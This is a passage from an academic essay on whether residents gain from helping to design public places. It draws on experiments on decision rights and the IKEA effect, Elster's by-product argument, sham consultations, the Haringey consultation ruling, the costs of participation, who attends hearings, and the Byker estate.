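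Questionnaires are limited because people can say they are satisfied without giving anything up. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013), published in *Econometrica* in 2014, presents a way to measure in money how much people value making a decision themselves.

In their experiment, two people who don't know each other's identity play a game for points that they can exchange for cash. One is the "principal", who starts with the right to decide, and the other is the "agent". Whoever ends up deciding picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level is also the percentage chance that the project will succeed, and the person who decides pays for it. Usually each player earns more from a different project. The game then runs as follows:

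1. The agent privately chooses a project and an effort level, which will count only if he gets to decide.
2. The principal, who can't see his choices, names the lowest effort from him at which she would hand over the decision.
3. She chooses a project and an effort level of her own, in case she keeps it.
4. The computer compares the agent's effort with her minimum. If he has met it, he decides. If not, she does.

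Naming a minimum makes the principal reveal the point at which she doesn't mind who decides. If she names 40, she would rather decide herself than leave the decision to an agent who makes an effort of 39, but she is just willing to leave it to one who makes an effort of 40. Her choices therefore describe two gambles that she treats as equally good, one in which she decides and one in which an agent who makes only the minimum effort decides.

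*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020), a replication with almost the same title as the original study, gives an example. A successful project pays 180 points to the player who prefers it and 140 to the other, and a failed one pays both players 100. The principal chooses an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points, and sets a minimum effort of 40 for the agent. If she keeps the decision, she has a 60 per cent chance of 144 points (180 − 36) and a 40 per cent chance of 64 (100 − 36). If she hands it to an agent who makes an effort of exactly 40 and picks his own favourite project, she pays nothing for his effort and has a 40 per cent chance of 140 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. On average, she gets 112 points if she keeps the decision and 116 if she hands it over.

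In the second part of the experiment, the principal sees both gambles again as plain lotteries, mixed in random order with those from her other games. Nobody tells her where they come from, and she no longer has a decision to keep or give away. For each lottery, she states the smallest sure payment she would take instead. The computer then makes a random offer. She gets the offer if it is at least as high as the amount she stated and plays the lottery if it isn't, so she does best by answering honestly.

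Suppose she says 96 points for the lottery from her own decision and 112 for the one from the agent's (these two figures are invented). In the game she had treated the two as equally good, yet as plain lotteries one is worth 16 points more to her. Something in the game must have made up the difference, and the obvious candidate is that she was the one deciding:

value of the lottery under her own control + value of the decision right = value of the delegated lottery

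96 + 16 = 112

If she had cared only about the payoffs, she would have had no reason to insist on an effort of 40. Even with an agent who made almost no effort, the delegated gamble would have paid her at least 100, more than the 96 she thought her own gamble was worth. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap either. A cautious principal may dislike a gamble that could leave her with 64 points, but she dislikes it in both parts of the experiment.

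Sixteen is 16.7 per cent of 96, a ratio chosen to match what Bartling and colleagues found. Across ten versions of the game, their 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, valued the delegated lotteries 16.7 per cent more on average than those they controlled themselves. About 83 per cent put a positive value on deciding, and 16 per cent a negative one. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the value of the decision right, so it wasn't just a small fixed sum that people would pay for the fun of being in charge.

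People valued the right to decide less when their interests clashed strongly with the agent's. Bartling and colleagues suggest that deciding is more comfortable when the choice is also good for the other person. If so, neighbours who want roughly the same kind of square might enjoy deciding about it more than neighbours who disagree strongly about a market.

The experimenters also asked what people would pay to roll the dice that settled their winnings, instead of letting the experimenter roll them. Although the principals had given up money to make choices that affected the result, 91 per cent of them would pay nothing to roll the dice, which didn't affect it. This fits the view that taking part has value only if it makes a difference. But rolling dice is much less interesting than discussing the design of a square, so the finding doesn't show that ineffective meetings are worthless to everyone.

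A principal who misjudged the odds and set her minimum too high would have produced the same gap as one who liked to decide. To guard against this, Bartling and colleagues had subjects answer test questions before playing, showed principals both gambles side by side and let them revise their choices. The average payout of the delegated lotteries was also 7.1 per cent higher, so the principals could in principle have noticed that they were turning down money. The precautions make confusion a less likely explanation, but we can't be sure that every student worked out what a 40 per cent chance was worth.

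The experiment separates control almost completely from the other benefits of taking part. A principal picks one of two ready-made projects and a number, which takes some thought but little creativity. She never meets the agent, and she makes nothing she could become attached to. Bartling and colleagues can't tell how much of the 16.7 per cent comes from liking to decide and how much from disliking having someone else decide. The difference matters for the residents, because a resident who dislikes being controlled by someone else may not be much happier under a committee of her neighbours. As with the child's teddy bear, valuing the right to decide doesn't make it good for the residents.

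### Deciding in pairs

Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cologne with 210 people. Sixty played the principal alone and valued the decision right at 17.0 per cent, very close to the original figure. Another sixty played the principal in fixed pairs. Partners could message each other and had to agree on every choice. The pairs valued the decision right at 17.6 per cent, almost the same as those who played alone.

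That average combines two groups that valued the decision right very differently. After the game, each partner was asked whether they had felt excluded from the decisions and whether they had given up at some point. In 21 pairs, both partners answered no to both questions, and these pairs valued the decision right at 8.6 per cent. In the other nine pairs, at least one partner had felt excluded or had given up, and the value was 38.7 per cent. Partners in these nine pairs were also more likely to confirm a proposal before exchanging any messages about it.

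The people who worked together well cared less about keeping the decision, but this doesn't show how much they valued deciding together. The measure compares a pair that decides with a pair that hands the decision to an outside agent. Both partners had already talked the game through by the time they learned who would decide, so they had that conversation whether or not they delegated. A pair could have greatly enjoyed working together and still not have minded whether the agent made the final decision.

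It is also unclear why the troubled pairs were so reluctant to give up control. Perhaps people who have just lost an argument with their partner don't want to give way to a stranger too. Or perhaps pairs who hardly talked made more mistakes, and those mistakes look like a desire for control. Nine pairs are too few to tell. In the abstract of their 2023 version, Buffat and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

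### Being heard too late

People can have a say in a decision without having the right to make it. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in which 179 students received a goal for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest couldn't give it at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke too late to influence the goal thought it less fair, but still fairer than those who couldn't speak did.

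An opinion given after the decision can't change it, so influence doesn't explain why the late speakers gave higher ratings than the silent students. The further rise for those who spoke in time probably comes from the chance of influence. Lind and his colleagues concluded that people care about being heard as well as about having a chance to influence the decision. The usual explanation for why being heard matters is that a person who listens to you shows that you count, which is close to what recognition means here.

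The result is a problem for a strict version of the conditional view, which would imply that the late speakers gained nothing. But the late speakers also reported more control than the silent students, which is odd if they had fully understood that the goal was final. Some of them may have half-hoped that a good argument would still change it. Besides, the students were rating fairness, and a person can find a procedure fairer without being any better off. The result does suggest that officials could gain some goodwill by holding a hearing that changes nothing.

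Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say can also make people angrier. In their study, someone else gave the subjects an unfair share of a reward. Subjects who had a say could be more content with their share than those who had none, but if they learned that their peers also thought it unfair, they could be more dissatisfied. Folger called this the frustration effect. It makes sense, because a person who has explained what is wrong and then sees it happen anyway can no longer blame the decision-maker's ignorance.

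Folger's result may be the better guide for a town. A student in a laboratory experiment who comments too late to affect the goal probably never discusses it again after the session, but residents whose objections the council ignored will keep meeting one another for years. They have plenty of time to discover that everyone else raised the same objections.

In 2010, Craig Knight and Alexander Haslam ran experiments that came closer to design. People worked in a bare office, one where the experimenter had arranged plants and pictures, or one where they had arranged these themselves. Others arranged the office, and then the experimenter rearranged it. People felt better and got more done in a decorated office than in a bare one, and did best when they had decorated it themselves. This extra benefit shrank when the experimenter rearranged the office. But someone who arranges her own desk can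 put the plant where it doesn't block the light, so part of the benefit of decorating probably came from having a better office. The drop after the experimenter's changes could also be partly due to a worse arrangement.

### Things people made themselves

Experiments with consumer goods hold the result fixed more easily, because a factory can make any number of identical boxes. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely published the best-known ones in 2012 and named what they found the IKEA effect. In the first, some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box, while others were given an assembled one to inspect. The builders offered an average of $0.78 for the box, and the others offered $0.48. In another experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes. Other people bid 5 cents for this crumpled origami, but those who had folded it bid about 23 cents, nearly as much as the 27 cents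 other people bid for origami by experts.

The effect depended on finishing the object and keeping it intact. When participants built a small Lego model and then took it apart, they no longer valued it more than one they hadn't built. Those who had to stop before the last steps of assembling an IKEA box bid less than half as much as those who completed one, though this may be partly because an unfinished box is worth less. One would expect something like this from the kind of conditional value Anderson and Korsgaard describe. The results also suggest that the people who worked on UTOPIA might have felt less attached to their unused system than residents would to a finished square.

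The builders, though, were following instructions and had no say in what the box looked like, so they weren't designing it. Nikolaus Franke, Martin Schreier and Ulrike Kaiser (2010) studied customers who designed products for themselves with online tools for choosing colours and patterns. Across five studies, people would pay more for a product because they had designed it, even when the researchers allowed for the effort of designing and for the better fit that a self-designed product usually has. A feeling of accomplishment explained much of the difference, and the effect was larger when the product turned out well and when people thought they had contributed a lot to it. A resident whose bench design ended up as a catalogue bench after five rounds of revision would presumably feel little of that accomplishment.

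Later experiments support the basic effect but make its cause less certain. Marko Sarstedt and colleagues replicated it in 2017 with a somewhat different design. Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood (2018) found that children begin to value their own creations more highly at about age five. Making the task more laborious did not strengthen the effect in five- and six-year-olds, and ownership alone did not explain it. Marsh and her colleagues suggest that children come to see what they have made as connected with who they are.

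It is unclear how much this attachment benefits people. Unlike the woman with the blue tile, the origami folders held a false belief, because they expected other people to share their high opinion of their frogs. The objects were also small and private. A person who designs a scarf gets the whole scarf, while a resident who designs a public square with 29 others shares the result, including the steps she voted against. These experiments weren't designed to test whether attachment persists when thirty people share a design.

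### The experiment that is still missing

A small study of a care home seems to have come closest to separating the process from the result. In 2010 Craig Knight, Catherine Haslam and Alexander Haslam followed 27 older people who were moving into a new building. Residents on one floor decided together how to decorate the shared rooms, and staff decided for those on the other. The residents who had decided felt closer to one another and to the staff, reported greater well-being and used the shared rooms more. These differences were present one month and four months after the move.

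Those residents designed something together and then lived with it. But the two floors ended up with different rooms, and people who choose their own curtains may use a lounge more because they like the curtains, not because they took part in choosing them. With so few residents, one popular person or one unpleasant member of staff could also have changed how well a whole floor got along.

No published experiment appears to have had people design something together, kept the result the same across groups, and then followed the participants for years. The Indonesian villagers chose from a list and answered questions before anyone had built anything. The principals in Zurich decided alone, and the people who made boxes mostly worked alone. So the evidence is strongest for control and attachment, weaker for recognition, and almost absent for the claim Alexander and Dewey cared about most, that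 making a shared place with other people is itself good for those who do it.

It would be possible to run the missing experiment with two similar schools that each need a playground and a garden. At one school, chosen by coin toss, pupils and parents would design the playground with an architect, and at the other they would design the garden. Builders would then build both designs at both schools. Participants at both schools would have spent the same number of evenings designing with others, and each school would have one place it had designed and one designed by the other school. Researchers could return after one, five and ten years to ask people about both places, including parents who had never come to a meeting.

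This would show the value of having designed a particular place, but not the value of designing anything, since both schools would have done some designing. Measuring that would require a third school that received both places complete and spent its evenings on something else, such as a choir. The playground might still suit the school that designed it a little better, and it would take many sets of schools to average out the differences between them. The hardest part may be the ten years, since few research grants last that long.

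## Sham participation and the by-product objection

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with the two schools and found, ten years later, that people were better off for having designed their own playground or garden. A council might then start holding design meetings mainly because they are good for residents, much as it might open a swimming pool. Elster has an argument that holding them for that reason would be self-defeating.

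When someone asked the historian E. P. Thompson in 1980 whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact, he replied that this wasn't really the point. He said the rally showed that democracy was alive and gave people self-respect. Chartism, the movement of the 1830s and 1840s for working men's right to vote, had also been very good for the Chartists, he said, although they never got their Charter. Elster answers that no Chartist would have talked like this. He argues that the Chartists gained self-respect because they thought they might get the Charter and so fought for it seriously.

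His argument can be set out in five steps, of which he leaves the third and fourth unstated:

1. Political work satisfies people, educates them or gives them self-respect only if it has a serious purpose beyond those benefits.
2. The benefits are therefore essentially by-products, and people who make them the main purpose lose them.
3. Anyone who publicly justifies an institution mainly by these benefits is asking participants to treat them as its main purpose.
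4. Participants who do so will not take the institution's decisions seriously enough to benefit.
5. So an institution that people justify mainly in this way defeats itself.

Elster criticises a view he traces from Mill to Pateman, that politics is an end in itself. In the extreme form of this view, politics is not about anything, and citizens simply display their excellence or solidarity. Elster prefers a politics in which people argue in public to settle substantive questions. He thinks these questions, and the shortage of time for settling them, make debate urgent. But he doesn't deny that the Chartists gained something. His first premise is about when people get the benefits of taking part, so he assumes there are some. Even if his whole argument succeeds, taking part can still have process value, but that value can't be the main justification.

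### Benefits that people can aim at

The first premise is too strong for some of the benefits of designing together. People enrol in evening classes to learn, and they do. Mock trials help law students get better at weighing evidence, although the verdicts have no legal effect. A widower may join a choir because he is lonely and have friends there a year later. He would probably make fewer if he treated each rehearsal as a search for friends and never learned the tenor part. Elster is therefore right that he has to pay some attention to the singing, but he needn't think it matters more than the company.

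Control and recognition fit the premise better. Nobody can gain control over a square through a process that doesn't affect decisions about it. An engineer who answers a resident's objection only to cheer her up has not treated it as something that might be right.

Elster compares politics to chess. He thinks a player who claimed to play for the elegance of the game, and not to win, would be in bad faith, because there is no elegant way of losing. But such a player may be engaged in striving play, trying to win for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, adds that the player has to put this reason out of her mind during the game, or she will make some very odd moves. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who enjoyed the game so much that he kept giving his father money to prolong it. A resident who reopened the question of the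 market in March because she would miss the Tuesday meetings would be making the same mistake as the son.

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of aim that people can't pursue directly. Someone who keeps reminding herself to relax will fail, but she can start a jigsaw in order to relax and then think only about the jigsaw. With the second kind, such as love, the motive itself defeats the aim. A man who is devoted to his wife only for the pleasure it gives him doesn't love her, even when he isn't thinking about the pleasure.

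Residents can come for most of the benefits of taking part and still get them, as people can with relaxation. Camp, in a commentary on Nguyen, notes that people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for their health or for company. Recognition is more like love in that the wrong motive can spoil it, but the motive that matters is the council's. A resident who came for company and then argued hard about the drains can still get a serious answer, unless the officials are listening only so that she will feel heard.

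### What a council could put in its invitation

Elster lets outside observers count the benefits to participants. He thinks it made sense for Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, to praise American democracy for its side effects, because Tocqueville was assessing a working system from a distance. *Democracy's "Free School"* (Dzur, 2010) discusses one of Tocqueville's examples, the jury, which Tocqueville saw as a free school for the public. He could count what jurors learned as a benefit of the jury system, while the jurors themselves concentrated on reaching the right verdict. A council could divide the work in the same way, with residents concentrating on the design of the square while an official records the friendships they form.

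Elster adds that the people who design a constitution may secretly have such side effects in mind, as long as they don't appeal to them in public. This secrecy is a problem, because an official who runs meetings for reasons she couldn't tell the residents is managing them, even if she does it kindly. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while the principle behind it stayed hidden. Bernard Williams later used the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for a morality that an enlightened few apply and keep from everyone else.

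We can test a justification by imagining it in the council's letter inviting people to the first meeting. The council might write that it has to decide what to do with the empty lot, that it will build what the residents design, and that people who take part in such projects often enjoy them. Nobody would lose interest in the square after reading this. The council might instead write that it doesn't much mind what happens to the lot but thinks the meetings would do people good. Elster is right about this second letter, which would insult some residents and lead others to treat the meetings like a keep-fit class.

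A third letter is harder to judge. In the worked example, the residents' square came out ahead of a slightly better one only because taking part was worth something to them. A council that chose it for that reason could write that an architect would probably design a slightly better square, but that it thinks residents would rather design their own. Residents could agree and still try to design the best square they can. Similarly, members of an amateur theatre company know that professionals would perform *The Cherry Orchard* better and that the company exists for its members' sake, but they still rehearse until eleven at night to perform it as well as they can.

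So Elster's third step is mistaken. The benefits to participants can be the main public reason for letting them do a job without becoming their aim while they do it, but the job has to be worth doing. If the council dug up a perfectly good square every five years so that new residents could redesign it, people would soon see the work was pointless, and the benefits would probably disappear, as Elster predicts.

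The justification also has to satisfy people who don't take part. Tocqueville wrote that he did not know whether juries were useful to people with lawsuits, but that he was sure they were good for the jurors. A juror can read this and still try the case carefully, but a defendant may object to having his liberty put at risk to educate the jurors. He needs to hear that juries reach good verdicts. For the same reason, the third letter would not satisfy a neighbour who never comes to a meeting.

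### A council that has already chosen

Suppose a council privately chooses an architect's plan in October, then holds design workshops for residents from November to March. A skilled facilitator encourages ideas that resemble the plan and lets the others drop. In April the council presents the plan as the residents' own design. They recognise enough of their ideas in it to be proud, and nobody ever finds out. Arnstein would put this sham participation on one of the lowest rungs of her ladder, but the residents still enjoyed taking part.

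If process value is just a good feeling, the residents have all of it. That feeling may even be fairly easy to produce, since the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment thought a procedure was fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change anything. But if process value depends on real influence, the residents only think they have it.

Nozick (1974) described a more extreme case in *The Experience Machine*. His machine gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They don't know they are in the tank. Nozick asked whether we should plug in for life and expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

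In 1989 Nozick added a case closer to the workshops. A man is proud of his art, but he never finds out that the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it and laugh at him behind his back. Nozick points out that the man wants people to admire his work, not merely to believe that they do, though his pleasure depends on that belief. Likewise, the residents are pleased because they believe they designed their square, but they didn't. Nozick also imagined a tank in which everyone shares the same illusion, and found it less objectionable than floating alone, though still objectionable. The thirty residents are in a similar position, because they can spend years reminding one another how they got the steps moved.

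Many people share Nozick's reaction. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* cites a 2014 study by Weijers in which 84 per cent of participants were averse to plugging in. Their reasons are less clear. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that Nozick's passage may work like a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it. Some may dislike the tank or distrust the machinery, and others may prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, with no information about their life outside it, only about half wanted to leave.

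The workshops avoid some of these complications. Nobody has to live in a tank, the workshops really happen, and the residents are wrong mainly about where the design came from. But someone who thinks that only feelings matter could reply that we dislike the case because such secrets usually come out. A resident might find a drawing dated October, and the residents would be furious.

Even so, the residents would be furious that the council had been making fools of them all winter. They would hardly say that everything had been fine until the drawing turned up. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that it isn't bad merely because discovering it makes us unhappy. A defender of the feelings-only view can still call the residents confused, but they seem to have finally understood their situation.

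Nozick's less famous "result machine" produces whatever result a person would have produced herself, and it adds her contribution to any joint activity. An architect who could predict exactly what the residents would design could do the same for them, and the council would not have to hold meetings or deceive anyone.

Nozick objected that his machines live our lives for us. This seems much more serious when a machine does everything than when a council designs one square. But the residents would still have no control over the square, just as a tenant has no control over her kitchen when her landlord happens to install the one she would have picked.

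### Influence that changes little

In the workshops, nothing the residents did could have changed the plan. In other cases, people could have changed the result but didn't, or could have changed only a small part of it.

All thirty residents might want shade, benches and no market from the start. The architect draws this, and nobody proposes anything else. The residents had control, because the council would have built a market if they had asked for one. But they may have gained little else from the meetings, since they had no objections to answer and needed little judgement.

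It also matters why the participants agreed. Elster says he would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it, because people can change what they really want when they see what the majority wants. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this, since by then they sincerely agree with the majority. To help detect such changes, the organisers could ask everyone to write down what they want before the first meeting. If six people wrote "market" and none of them mentioned it again, the organisers should ask them why.

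A resident who loses a vote may gain more than people who agreed from the start. She might propose a pond, and the group might spend two evenings working out how far a toddler could get from the benches before a parent noticed, then vote against it by 24 to 6. Nothing she argued for gets built, but she has used her judgement, and 29 people have had to consider her idea. One way to tell her case from a sham is to ask whether persuading her neighbours could have got the pond built. She needed to persuade ten more of them, whereas in the council's workshops persuading all of them would have made no difference.

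Sometimes an authority settles the main question itself and consults people on the rest. The London borough of Haringey did this when central government cut the funding for council tax benefit, which had reduced poorer households' local tax bills, and the council had to draw up its own scheme. Goudie (2014), in *Consultation*, reports that the council sent out a document explaining that the new scheme would affect everyone below pensionable age who had been receiving the benefit. In a questionnaire, it asked how to share the reduction among them. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014), Paul Nicholson, a clergyman and anti-poverty campaigner, objected that other councils were absorbing the cut themselves and that Haringey was not consulting anyone about whether to do the same.

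Haringey's question mattered because the answer would affect how much people had to pay. But a claimant could have answered it carefully without realising that the council had any alternative to passing on the cut. The UK Supreme Court ruled in October 2014 that fairness required the council to mention the alternatives briefly and to explain why it had rejected them. This seems to leave a council free to consult on only part of a decision, as long as it is open about the rest. If it has already fixed the layout of a square, it can still invite residents to spend an evening choosing the colour of the benches. They would have real control over a small thing, but the evening would become a sham if the council described it as designing the square.

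Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, described three purposes of consultation: it is likely to produce better decisions, it spares people a sense of injustice, and it reflects the democratic principle. An undetected sham could spare people a sense of injustice as well as a real consultation could. But it would not improve the decision, because the council does not intend to use what it hears, and it would only appear to reflect the democratic principle.

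### What has to be true for each benefit

The court also relied on four conditions for fair consultation from a case of 1985, which UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) lists:

- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It must give them enough time to do so.
- It must conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

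The UK Supreme Court notes in its press summary that the same requirements of fairness apply whether the duty to consult comes from statute or common law.

The council that chose its plan in October fails the first condition, and the rest of its process can't make up for that. A council that met all four conditions would give residents recognition, because it would treat their objections as possibly right. But it wouldn't have to give them control, because it could consider every letter honestly and still build what it first proposed. To give them control, it would also have to commit to building what residents choose, within limits it announces at the start.

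The other benefits have different conditions, and the deceived residents meet some of them.

| Benefit | What has to be true | What the deceived residents have |
|---|---|---|
| Using abilities | The tasks take judgement, and people have time to get into them | Most of it, though they are working on a problem the council has already settled |
| Learning | What people hear is true, and they have a chance to understand it | What they learned about drainage and budgets, along with a false belief about how their council decides |
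| Control | Different choices by the residents would have led to a different square | None |
| Recognition | Those who decide consider objections on their merits and give their real reasons | None from the council, though the residents may have given it to one another |
| Ties | People come to know one another and stay in touch | Nearly all of them |
| Attachment | Something in the result came from them | The feeling, based largely on a mistake |

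So the deceived residents have still gained something. Two who became friends over the cardboard model would have no reason to end the friendship if they found out the truth. The benefits they lack are mostly those that depend on a real connection between their choices and the square, as one would expect if the value of designing it is conditional. Even the recognition they gave one another is slightly hollow, because they were answering each other's objections to settle something the council had already settled.

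The false belief about the council could also do harm later. A resident who thinks the council moved the steps because of the workshops may spend another winter taking part when it announces a consultation on the library, and she may tell her sceptical neighbour that it is worth coming.

Residents usually can't tell from inside a workshop whether their choices count, because a sham workshop can be run in much the same way as a real one. They can ask the council to write down before the first meeting what it has already decided, what it will leave to them, and on what grounds it might overrule them. Afterwards, the council could publish the proposals it rejected, with its reasons. A dishonest council could lie in these documents, but residents could check them against the dates on the drawings. An honest council that was leaving residents only the colour of the benches would have to admit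 it in advance. Six people might then come instead of thirty, but they would know what they could decide.

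## The costs of taking part and the people who do not

Even an honest design process takes up people's evenings. In the worked example, taking part was worth 3 to a resident, but that figure left out the time she gave up. If thirty residents each attend forty meetings of two and a half hours, they spend 3,000 hours in total, about as much as one person works in a year and eight months, and the architect is probably the only one there being paid. A retired man who values the evenings he gives up at 1 ends up 2 better off, while a nurse on early shifts who values hers at 5 ends up 2 worse off, even though she enjoyed the designing as much as he did. Neighbours who never came get the same square but none of the value of taking part.

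### What participants give up

By the 1990s participation had become routine in development aid. Villagers drew maps of their fields, ranked their problems and sat on committees that looked after new pumps. Cooke and Kothari (2001), in *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, collected criticisms of this practice from social scientists and development specialists. By "tyranny" they mean an unjust and illegitimate use of power, and they suggest several ways participation can lead to it. Facilitators may override a village's existing, legitimate way of making decisions. Group discussions may strengthen people who were already powerful. Participatory methods may replace methods that would have served people better.

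David Mosse, one of the contributors, had worked on a farming project in western India. He describes villagers who learned what the project could supply and asked for that, so their stated needs confirmed what its staff already had in mind. Cooke's own chapter uses a well-known story about a family in Texas who drive to Abilene and back on a very hot day for a bad meal. Afterwards they discover that none of them had wanted to go and each had agreed to please the others. A design group could likewise spend months on a plan that none of its members wants.

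Barry Knight disliked the book. In his review, also titled *Participation*, he wrote that there was a case to be made about the tyranny of participation, but that the book had buried it in jargon. "Tyranny" does seem too strong for a planning meeting that anyone can leave. It fits better where an agency gives a village money for a pump only if people join its committee, because if they refuse, they go without the pump. According to the publisher's description, the book defends people's "legitimate decision not to participate on others' terms". That idea is useful even to people who find the rest overstated.

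Participants can also be disappointed. Victor Udoewa, a designer who worked at NASA, argues in *An introduction to radical participatory design* (2022) that communities feel more let down by a participatory project than by an ordinary one, because they expected it to be different. He adds that the inviting organisation keeps the power to decide whom to invite, when and to what. He calls such projects "colonial". The word is a stretch for a council working with its own residents, but his point about invitations still applies.

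The architect Ralph Erskine rebuilt the Byker estate in Newcastle from 1969. According to Glynn (2015), in *Good Homes*, the pilot scheme probably had more direct input from tenants than any other housing on the estate, but was probably among the least successful. The architects learned from its faults and built better homes for other people. The pilot tenants came to resent being guinea pigs, and Erskine thought there should be money to go back and improve the early homes.

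The costs can be higher for people who already have a hard time. *In the details* (2020) describes two projects in which researchers designed technology with disabled children. One child, Quin, who had suffered early trauma, became very upset when a prototype was too unstable for what Quin wanted to do and other children began using it for their own ideas. Quin started smashing parts of it. One researcher gave Quin full attention, set firm limits and gave Quin a chance to explain, then told the group that the equipment had just been thoroughly tested. In another group, a boy called Ian had so many ideas that he took up all of one researcher's attention, leaving the other three children to share the second researcher.

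The researchers had to weigh the children's right to take part against their protection from harm. Leaving Quin out would have prevented a bad afternoon, but adults would have had to guess what children like Quin wanted. The researchers also report that only a few studies have examined the long-term benefits people often assume participatory design brings, and that those studies found limited benefits. That makes it harder to tell a child or parent that the bad afternoons will be worth it.

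### Paying people and asking less of them

In response to these problems, Udoewa proposes making people from the community full and equal members of the design team throughout. He also thinks they should be paid fairly relative to the professionals, and criticises several projects that set out to "decolonise" research but paid participants nothing. At £15 an hour, the thirty residents' 3,000 hours would cost the council £45,000. Some councils would rather spend that money on trees, but they should at least recognise that the residents are then in effect donating £45,000 of work.

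Pay can make up for lost overtime or cover a babysitter. It helps less when someone is too tired to think after work or has stopped speaking to her neighbour. A fee would not have helped the tenants on the Oregon housing team much either. They needed to share in setting the agenda, and the university would have had to give up some of its power to allow that. Udoewa admits that designers in companies and public bodies find his approach much harder to use than academics do.

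Organisers can also ask less of participants. Erskine's team worked in Byker itself, in a former funeral parlour. Watson and Fisch, in *Power to all people*, report that the office had one of only four telephones in the area, so people sat around the walls of the old mourning room waiting to make calls. Longfield quotes Erskine on the children who came in out of the rain and the notices about lost tricycles in the window. Glynn calls this everyday contact arguably the most successful part of the approach. A woman waiting for the telephone could mention, with no extra effort, that her stairwell was draughty. But the architect would then design the new stairwell, so she would use few of her own abilities and have no control over the design. Smaller commitments make taking part easier but remove most of its benefits.

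### Who comes to the meetings

The best data on who turns up come from housing hearings in Massachusetts. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government*, went through the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns and recorded everyone who spoke about a proposal to build more than one home. They found 3,123 speakers and matched 2,580 of them to the state voter register.

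| | People who spoke | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Years registered at their address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share who were women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of elections in which they voted | 50% | 27% |

The register doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers looked this up for the 85 people who had spoken in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39 per cent of the town but only 22 per cent of the speakers. The law may contribute to this, because towns must post a letter about each hearing to the nearby landowners on the tax list, while a tenant next door has to notice an announcement in the newspaper or at the town hall. Some speakers also had unusual resources. A man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars.

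About 63 per cent of comments at the hearings opposed the proposed housing, and fewer than 15 per cent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in these towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes despite local zoning rules. The comparison isn't perfect, because people can support affordable housing in general and still dislike a block planned next door, but the gap is large. Older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to object, so bringing in more young people who felt strongly enough to come would probably not have changed the balance much. People who expect a building to spoil their street have a stronger reason to spend an evening at the town hall than people who think it would be fine.

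The Massachusetts meetings were hearings, and meetings to design a playground might attract more parents and fewer objectors. But a design group that requires forty evenings could easily draw an even narrower set of people. When the Massachusetts towns held meetings online, participants were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than other voters. Other evidence suggests that Massachusetts isn't unusual. In *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics*, Yoder (2020) found large inequalities in who comments at city council meetings in California and Texas.

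Who takes part affects the value of the process as well as the decisions. A homeowner who votes regularly and has lived in the same street for seventeen years already has some control over her surroundings, and people probably listen to her. Someone who packs boxes all day and can't put up a shelf at home may gain more from helping to design a square, but she is less likely to respond to an open invitation.

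### Choosing people by lot

A lottery can change who takes part. In 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' panel on how the country should cut its emissions, wrote to 30,000 households. Roughly 1,700 people offered to take part, and the organisers drew 110 of them by lot so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and level of concern about climate change. They paid members £150 for each weekend.

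A lottery like this corrects the imbalances that its organisers choose to measure. It also reaches people with no particular complaint, who would seldom come to a hearing in Massachusetts. But no one volunteered from more than nine in ten of the households that got a letter. A 25-year-old who gives up several weekends to discuss heat pumps may not be typical of people her age, even if the panel has the right number of people in that age group.

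When a lottery picks the design panel, the people who aren't drawn get none of the benefits of designing. If a neighbourhood has 6,000 adults and the panel has 30 seats, each adult has one chance in 200. Drawing a new panel every year for ten years would reach 300 people, or 5 per cent. Those left out may trust a panel that resembles them more than they would trust one full of homeowners, and they may get a better square from it. But they won't learn to read a site plan or make friends while working on the cardboard model. A lottery is worth using because it distributes the chance of these benefits fairly, but most people will never be drawn.

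### How many people stayed in Byker

Many of the people consulted about the new Byker estate never lived there, and many of its eventual residents moved in without having been consulted. By 1963 the council had put Byker, a working-class district of Victorian terraces, into its clearance programme. A researcher, Richard Batley, surveyed residents a few years later and found that 80 per cent approved of demolition and rebuilding, and 67 per cent wanted to stay in Byker. In 1968 a group of local clergy, community workers and residents asked the council for regular information, consultation, and a building programme that would let a high proportion of people stay. The request caused twenty-five minutes of uproar among councillors, but the council later appointed Erskine, who promised to rehouse residents without breaking family ties.

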